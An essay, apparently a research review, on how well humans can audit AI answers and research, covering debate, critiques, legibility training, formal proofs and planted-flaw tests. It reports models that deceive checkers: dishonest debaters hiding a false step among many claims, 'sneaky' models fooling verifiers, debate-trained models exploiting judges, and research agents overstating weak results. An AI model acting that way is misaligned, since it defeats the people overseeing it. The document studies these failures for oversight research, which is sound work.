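Seven minutes without a search engine is a severe restriction, so the second study relaxed it. Over several weeks, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on surgery, law and translation into Lojban. For each question, participants used a slider to show which answer they favoured and how strongly, first before seeing GPT-4's answer, then after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer.

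Even with more time and internet access, participants did not outperform GPT-4. Those given suggested research questions scored 73%, and those without them scored 74%. After their research, both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true in the second wave of the study, when participants earned an extra $15 for almost every question they got right. The research had some value, because participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but it didn't usually turn them against a wrong answer.

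Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. Someone who finds that three of GPT-4's minor claims are true may take this as support for its conclusion. That is plausible, but the search results could also explain the effect. If the web pages that are easiest to find support the same wrong answer that GPT-4 gave, an unbiased reader would become more confident in it too. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to randomly assign some participants to research the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers.

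The study's closest comparison is a separately recruited group of ten people who had only web search. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing those answers seems to have moved nearly everyone's score towards GPT-4's 75%, including the scores of people who might have done better without them.

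With ten participants, this result is only suggestive. Unless the top two happened to know these subjects, they closed most of their knowledge gap in about 20 minutes per question. The facts that would have exposed many of GPT-4's errors were therefore available online, and the other participants may have missed them partly because they already had an answer. The experiment would be worth repeating with more participants and days instead of minutes for each question.

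### Why the auditor adds less as the model improves

Whether an audit improves on the model's own accuracy depends on three quantities. Let e be the share of answers that the model gets wrong, r the share of those errors that the auditor corrects, and f the share of right answers that the auditor wrongly changes. Then

gain = e × r − (1 − e) × f

If an auditor never turns a right answer into a wrong one, f is zero and only the first term remains. To use hypothetical numbers, if a model is wrong 25% of the time and this auditor can correct 20% of its errors, the audit adds 5 percentage points of accuracy. If a better model is wrong 5% of the time and the auditor can correct 4% of its errors, the audit adds 0.2 points. The better model makes a fifth as many errors, but auditing it adds one twenty-fifth as much accuracy.

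The gain falls so quickly because r falls along with e. As a model learns more, it first stops making many of the mistakes that ordinary people can recognise, so the mistakes that remain are more likely to be ones the auditor can't recognise. This assumes that models improve in that order. If a model instead learned obscure facts but kept making careless slips, auditors could correct a growing share of its errors.

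After using Anthropic's newest model, Mollick (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its uneven performance "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression, but if it is right, the model makes fewer of the errors that auditors could catch most easily.

The second term of the formula also becomes more dangerous. In the first example, the auditor can wrongly change about one right answer in 15 before the audit does more harm than good. In the second, the limit is about one in 475. Even the factory workers with heat maps, who overruled just 1.4% of right predictions, would be well over that limit. The people in the first study by Recchia and colleagues gained about 9 points by correcting errors but lost about 13 by spoiling right answers, so they finished 4 points below the model.

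A broader review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Recchia and colleagues, fits this arithmetic. It pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Together they usually beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. We would expect this because people who are good at a task can correct more of the AI's errors and will spoil fewer of its right answers.

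Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses when people made decisions with an AI and gains when they created content with it, and auditing is closer to making decisions. The average loss is less certain for recent systems, because the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. All the experiments are old by the standards of current models.

An audit that raises accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points still corrects two answers in every thousand, and it may well be worth paying for if one of those errors would have killed a patient. An organisation can limit the damage from false alarms by letting auditors send answers for a second review but not change them.

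### Experts and models as fault-finders

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the auditor's knowledge stays fixed while the model's grows. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured how models already compare with expert auditors by giving experts and five language models the same auditing task. The researchers collected long answers to difficult questions, some sound and some flawed, and had specialists mark the errors. Other experts and the models then judged whether each answer, or each sentence of it, was sound, and in most cases had to explain what was wrong with it.

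| | Sound or flawed: expert | Sound or flawed: best model | Named the error: expert | Named the error: best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical exam questions | 57.7% | 84.2% | 34.4% | 66.2% |
| Legal arguments | 89.5% | 89.0% | 58.7% | 81.9% |
| Surgical arguments | 91.1% | 91.2% | 84.6% | 81.9% |
| Lojban arguments | 92.3% | 83.7% | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| Computer programs | 98.4% | 97.2% | – | – |
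| Right verdicts on a program, reached by faulty reasoning | – | – | 26.4% | 23.6% |

Experts were clearly ahead only in Lojban. The Lojban reviewers included someone who had chaired the committee that defines the language, and models have probably seen little text written in it. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are much stronger, so even this lead may have disappeared. The comparison is a little uneven, because the experts in Lojban and surgery judged only part of the material the models judged.

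In medicine, the doctors caught 44% of the flawed answers and rejected 8% of the sound ones. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, caught 78% of the flawed answers and rejected none of the sound ones. The test was unusually hard because Recchia and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong. The exam was also American, while most of the doctors were British general practitioners. A panel of doctors would probably have done better than a single doctor.

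More time does not seem to have solved the problem here either. The doctors who annotated the questions could search online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each, but they still agreed with the exam's answer key only 51% to 59% of the time.

In the last row, the argument reached the right conclusion about whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. Experts and models both found few of these faults. This may be partly because programmers disagree about what counts as a fault. In most cases, only one of the two original annotators had flagged one. The result is also consistent with how readily people overlook bad reasoning when they accept the conclusion.

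### Research that specialists rejected

Exam questions have short, known answers. Two evaluations from 2026 asked specialists to judge longer work, and in both the specialists found many problems.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents, both using Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the central question of one unpublished machine learning paper each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' write-ups as if they were conference submissions.

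The reviewers gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the programming without help and started from ideas much like the authors' own. But they dismissed those ideas after testing them on small datasets they picked by hand or generated, and they presented the weak negative results as real findings. The reviewers complained that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

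The auditors knew enough to catch these errors. The models had presumably read far more about machine learning than any one researcher could, but the auditors knew what a fair test of their own question would look like. This supports the objection that a model can know more than its auditors overall and still fail in ways they can see.

This case doesn't show how well specialists can audit research in general. The specialists knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They saw only two papers, both poor, so we can't tell whether they would have accepted a good one. They had also already answered the question themselves, which nobody will have done when a model makes a new discovery.

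Some of the faults could be caught without specialists, and getting the agents to address them was harder than catching them. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents' self-review never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

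The research organisation Epoch AI did something similar with its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, that Epoch gave to six models. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the graders applied the standards they expect of human work, and the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

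A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A model can therefore score well on benchmarks and still fall short in ways that people who do the work can recognise.

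## Aids for auditors who lack the knowledge

Epoch's graders could find flaws in the models' work because they do the same work themselves. An organisation without such people can try to reduce how much an auditor has to know. Most methods researchers have proposed hand part of the search for flaws to another AI model, a computer program or more people. The auditor still needs some knowledge, but what they need to know varies greatly between methods.

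### Critiques from a model

A critique is a model's list of possible flaws in an answer, and the auditor decides which objections are right. A critique of the melanoma rationale might point out that many harmless moles are asymmetric too. This would give a lay reader the fact they lacked and prompt them to compare it with the explanation, covering two of the four steps from flaw to rejection. But the reader would still have to decide whether to believe the critique, and someone who didn't already know the fact can't easily tell it from an invented one.

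People who read a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries (Saunders et al., 2022). Summaries are a favourable case because a reader can check each criticism against the original text. *ExCritique* (2026) tested a visual tool for inspecting large numbers of AI-generated explanations alongside automated quality scores. Even in a short session, people found more problematic explanations with it than with a baseline tool.

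Counting the flaws a critic finds leaves out its false criticisms. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are flawed, and a critic objects to 16 of the flawed answers but also to 16 of the 80 sound ones. An auditor who accepts every objection rejects one sound answer for every flawed answer caught. To do better, the auditor has to tell good objections from bad ones, which takes the subject knowledge the auditor lacks.

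A strong critic makes fewer false criticisms. In the audit of medical exam answers by Recchia and colleagues, the best model caught far more of the flawed answers than the doctors, without rejecting any sound ones. An organisation with a critic that good might do better to follow it than to let a general practitioner overrule it. But then nobody would check the critic, and a critic that learned from much the same data as the model it criticises may miss the same errors.

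An auditor who doesn't know the field can catch some false criticisms but not others. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference tested AI reviews of research papers. The organisers checked 100 of the AI reviews for invented references, which anyone can do by looking the references up. Their survey also asked whether reviews made too much of minor issues, which only someone who knows the field can judge.

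A critique may also narrow what the auditor thinks about. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people scored a paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference scores were 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is very little evidence, but we would expect this pattern if the critique had anchored all four readers to the same opinion.

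### Debate before a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable models should argue for opposite answers while a judge who knows less decides between them. Each debater has a reason to search for flaws in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to. The proposal works only if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

A debate can also narrow a question until the judge can answer it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that has written a large change to some software. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model defends the function by tracing through it, and the second objects to a single step, which calls a library (a collection of ready-made code). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the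 documentation is for a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the software uses.

The experiments that made debate look promising gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In work by Khan and colleagues (2024), the models could read a text hidden from the judge, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges more. By contrast, Recchia and colleagues note that when a single model argued for one answer, judges agreed with it more often as the model got stronger, and so became less accurate.

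Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried debate on many more tasks, with weak language models as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the debaters had no private text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The paper also cites a 2026 result by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition should hold for an auditor who knows less than the model, but judging is harder when there is no text, because a dispute about what a document contains is much easier to settle than one about medicine.

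Two newer studies used human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Each person answered, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and then answered again. The lone adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

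| | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Lone adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The counts behind the second row show that the lone adviser didn't help because people mostly moved towards whatever answer it argued for. The share of people who were right fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong answer and rose from 62% to 84% when it argued for the right one. Their d' hardly changed (about 0.6 before and 0.7 after). In a debate, an AI argues for each answer, so a readiness to agree with AI gives neither an advantage.

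However, a real adviser would usually be right more than half the time. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right in 90% of cases, they would be right about 79% of the time, compared with the 70% they achieved with debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Assuming debate works equally well whichever side is right, people would still reject about 70% of the adviser's errors with debate, instead of 37% without it. An organisation that mainly fears the rare serious error might accept lower average accuracy to catch more of the errors.

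Carro and colleagues chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, and recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about their topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

This gain is less impressive than it looks. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. In a group that small, a final score of 57.6% is statistically compatible with guessing between the two answers. Because the group started below chance, it could have gained almost nine points just by becoming unsure and guessing. The final scores with debate and with a lone adviser are also too close to distinguish statistically in groups of this size. Similarly, reading arguments for both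 answers did not significantly raise people's overall score in the first study by Recchia and colleagues.

AI judges gave mixed results. With no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Replacing the human judge with a model to save money could therefore lose the benefit of the debates.

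The size of the knowledge gap also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in skill, but the success rate fell in all four games as the system under oversight got stronger.

### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

The most serious objection to debate came from Barnes and Christiano, who were trying to make it work. Their *Debate update* calls the problem obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater breaks a simple question into many difficult claims, at least one of which is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the false claim. If only one of 100 claims is false and the honest debater has to challenge one at random, the chance of picking the false one is 1%. Otherwise, the judge sees the honest debater attack a claim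 that turns out to be correct.

The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because a long argument with no flaw looks the same. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such arguments arose naturally in the earlier experiments, so training might well produce them without anyone intending it.

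In their remedy, the first debater, called the prover, still splits the argument into smaller claims, but the second, called the estimator, only gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then has to pick a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge. If the argument has a hidden flaw that neither debater can locate, the estimator wins by giving many of the claims low probabilities, because the prover can't show which probability is unreasonable.

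They prove that an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover on average, using about as much computation as the prover. However, some correct arguments lose too. If an argument needs 50 independent claims to be true and each has a probability of 99%, its conclusion has a probability of about 61%. At 95% each, that drops to about 8%. They call a conclusion unstable when it depends this heavily on small differences, and the method guarantees an honest prover a win only with a stable argument. In an auditor's terms, the method protects the catch rate but produces more false alarms.

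The proof also assumes that people answer the smallest questions correctly. An auditor with a consistent misconception violates that assumption. Carro and colleagues cite work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. They also cite an experiment in which debate training made models better at mathematics but taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

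### Reasoning that is easier to check

Another approach is to train the model to write reasoning that a weaker reader can follow. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this with primary-school mathematics problems. They trained a small model to judge whether solutions were correct, a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the small model would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that the small model would mark as correct. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful model's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky model's. A reader who doesn't know which kind of model wrote a solution therefore can't treat clear writing as evidence that it is correct.

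Everyone in that experiment could do the arithmetic, so they needed only clearer steps. Clear writing would help less when someone lacks the relevant facts. Part of the problem with the melanoma rationale was that it was already short and easy to follow.

Software can also help people follow reasoning that is hard to read. *When the Chain Breaks* describes ReasonDiag, a tool that splits a model's reasoning into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It searches the web for evidence about factual claims. For logical steps, it translates the sentences into formulas and uses a solver, a program for checking logic, to test whether the conclusion follows. It marks suspicious steps in red and draws arcs to the later steps that depend on them.

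The researchers tested the tool on 13 reasoning texts in which people had already marked the errors:

| | Share of faulty steps found | Share of flags that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReasonDiag | 80.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 with a simple prompt | 65.8% | 43.2% |

At these rates, ReasonDiag would find eight of every ten faulty steps and raise about 18 false flags, while the simple prompt would find six or seven and raise about nine. These figures are rough because the percentages seem to be averages over the 13 texts. The designers chose this trade-off because readers must go back to the whole text to find an error the tool misses, but need only dismiss a false flag. That is true for readers who can recognise a false flag, but most of the red marks will mislead readers who can't.

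One of the 16 people who tried the tool, a machine learning student, found a real error with very little knowledge of the subject. The question was about a New York Yankees player's batting record in 1977. The model first gave a figure with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established without having found any new evidence, a fault that someone who knows nothing about baseball can recognize. A mathematics student used the tool to trace a wrong answer to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed a one without reducing the next digit, but she needed to know how borrowing works.

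The 16 users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. The evaluation did not measure how many errors they caught with or without it, and in the medical experiments users' opinions have been a poor guide to how many errors they catch.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof so that the auditor doesn't have to read or understand its steps. An author writes both a theorem and its proof as code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and the computer checks that every step follows. However long the proof is, this catches the kind of hidden flaw that spoils debates. But the computer can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one that people care about.

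Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right to most readers, but it is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake would do no harm, because Lean would never accept a proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more of a problem, since Lean will accept a proof of it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so. One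 paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

Checking a theorem's formal statement can be a large job in itself. When the company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, the definitions needed to understand the statement took up about 5,600 lines. Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups, and describes the proof itself as by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out a group, because the theorem would then be false. It's weaker evidence that they don't let in too much, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

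The best example of this kind of audit is a five-expert committee's examination of OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. In Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee explains that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

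In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the Lean code's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was a bit too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on, another problem Lean can't detect.

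The computer saved the committee from verifying the proof line by line, but the audit still needed experts. Someone who had never studied quantum field theory could not have noticed that the theorem was too weak. Formal proof reduces how much an auditor has to check, but the remaining checks may need more expertise than most people in the field have.

Little of this carries over to diagnosis. Lean can show that a conclusion follows from definitions and assumptions, and a mathematical conclusion depends on nothing else. A diagnosis also depends on what is in the patient's body. Someone could write "every asymmetric mole is a melanoma" and "this mole is asymmetric" in Lean, and the computer would correctly confirm that, given those assumptions, the mole is a melanoma. The flaw in the rationale was the assumption about asymmetry, which a dermatologist knows is false from experience with real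 moles rather than from logic.

There is also no agreed formal definition of what a melanoma looks like in a photograph. Two dermatologists may disagree about whether a border is irregular, and most signs only make a disease more or less likely. ReasonDiag has a similar difficulty when it turns ordinary sentences into formulas, because even a small unstated assumption makes a step fail the test. A computer can usefully check the parts of a medical argument that are already mathematical, such as unit conversions in a drug dose, but somebody still has to confirm that the patient weight used in the calculation is correct.

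### Combining auditors

Another way to close a knowledge gap is to ask several people who know different things. Suppose one specialist catches 50% of flawed answers and another catches 40%, and each also rejects 10% of the sound ones. If their decisions are independent, at least one of them will object to 70% of the flawed answers and 19% of the sound ones. But d' rises only from 1.3 for the better specialist to 1.4 for the pair, so most of the increase in the catch rate comes from the pair being more ready to object.

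The pair would do better if they gave more weight to objections from whoever knows the subject. A pharmacist's objection should probably count for more than a radiologist's when the dispute is about a dose, and for less when it is about a shadow on an X-ray. Someone has to work out which subject each objection belongs to, but that is usually much easier than settling the objection.

Auditors who are all answering the same question can combine their answers by voting. Carro and colleagues report that confidence-weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards, the best result in their experiments with people. But individuals who had read the debates were right about 61% of the time, so combining their answers added only about four points. We would expect roughly this gain, because a majority vote among three independent people who are each right 61% of the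 time is right 66% of the time.

Weighting by confidence makes sense only if confident people are right more often. That was true here, where people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. In the experiments with lay readers and written explanations of moles, confidence predicted accuracy much less well.

Discussion after the debates did not improve accuracy. People who talked in groups were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Panels of AI judges show one way discussion can go wrong. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges who held the right answer against a majority gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who held a wrong answer against a majority corrected it only 8.6% of the time. When panels mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion improved accuracy. The researchers had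 instructed these judges to hold true or false beliefs, so human panels may behave differently.

These results support using auditors with different training and having them write down their verdicts before they talk to one another. They should also write their verdicts before reading the model's answer or an AI critique of it. Four auditors who have all read the same critique may provide little more than one opinion, and in the dermatology study, hiding the AI's suggestion afterwards did little to undo its influence.

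### Testing auditors with planted flaws

An organisation can test its auditors by giving them a mix of answers with planted errors and answers it knows to be sound. This gives each auditor a catch rate and a false alarm rate, so the organisation doesn't have to rely on job titles to judge ability. A relevant profession doesn't guarantee relevant knowledge, as with the tutors who judged praise no better than an online panel.

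The planted flaws have to be real flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a sensible way to check this. The researchers inserted a realistic flaw into each of a set of experiment designs from published machine learning papers. Human reviewers saw the original and altered designs side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the sounder one. After choosing, they learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. Without this step, an auditor who correctly sees that a planted "flaw" doesn't matter would get a lower score for it. The supposedly sound answers need checking too, because an auditor may find a real error in one.

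The main practical difficulty is the number of flaws. Suppose an auditor catches seven out of ten. The table gives the range of long-run catch rates that is reasonably compatible with that result, and with the same percentage on larger tests. (These are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions.)

| Planted flaws | Caught | Catch rate in the test | Plausible long-run catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
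| 10 | 7 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 40 | 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 60% to 78% |

With ten flaws, the organisation can't reliably tell a mediocre auditor from a very good one. An auditor who catches 90% of flaws in the long run would catch seven or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time, and one who catches only 40% would catch seven or more about 5% of the time. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of 72%. The organisation would need about 290 planted flaws per auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one who catches 70% and one who catches 80%.

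The sample also shrinks when the organisation wants to know which kinds of flaw each person misses. Forty flaws divided equally among wrong facts, wrong inferences, misread images and shortcuts leave ten of each, so the wide range in the first row applies again.

Planting flaws often enough to measure people's performance may change how they work. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether practice at finding an AI's mistakes would teach people when to rely on it. The 234 participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind its answer. In the practice session, people corrected the highlights, said whether the AI was right, and received feedback each time. A control group had no practice. Those who practised became no better at knowing when to rely on the AI, and they relied on it less overall.

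He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people underestimate it. The AI was wrong in half of the eight practice tasks, so their low opinion of it was fairly natural. An organisation that plants many flaws in the work of a model that is usually right could likewise teach its auditors to reject too much. It can reduce this risk by telling them how common errors are in real work, or by running the test separately from their ordinary audits.

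A high score also applies only to the kinds of flaw in the test. Someone has to know about an error to plant it, so the test leaves out errors that no one in the organisation would recognise. Sandwiching partly solves this, because outside specialists can supply flaws the organisation's auditors have never thought of. If the model knows more than the specialists too, the organisation could plant errors in subjects its auditors know less well and measure how quickly their catch rates fall.
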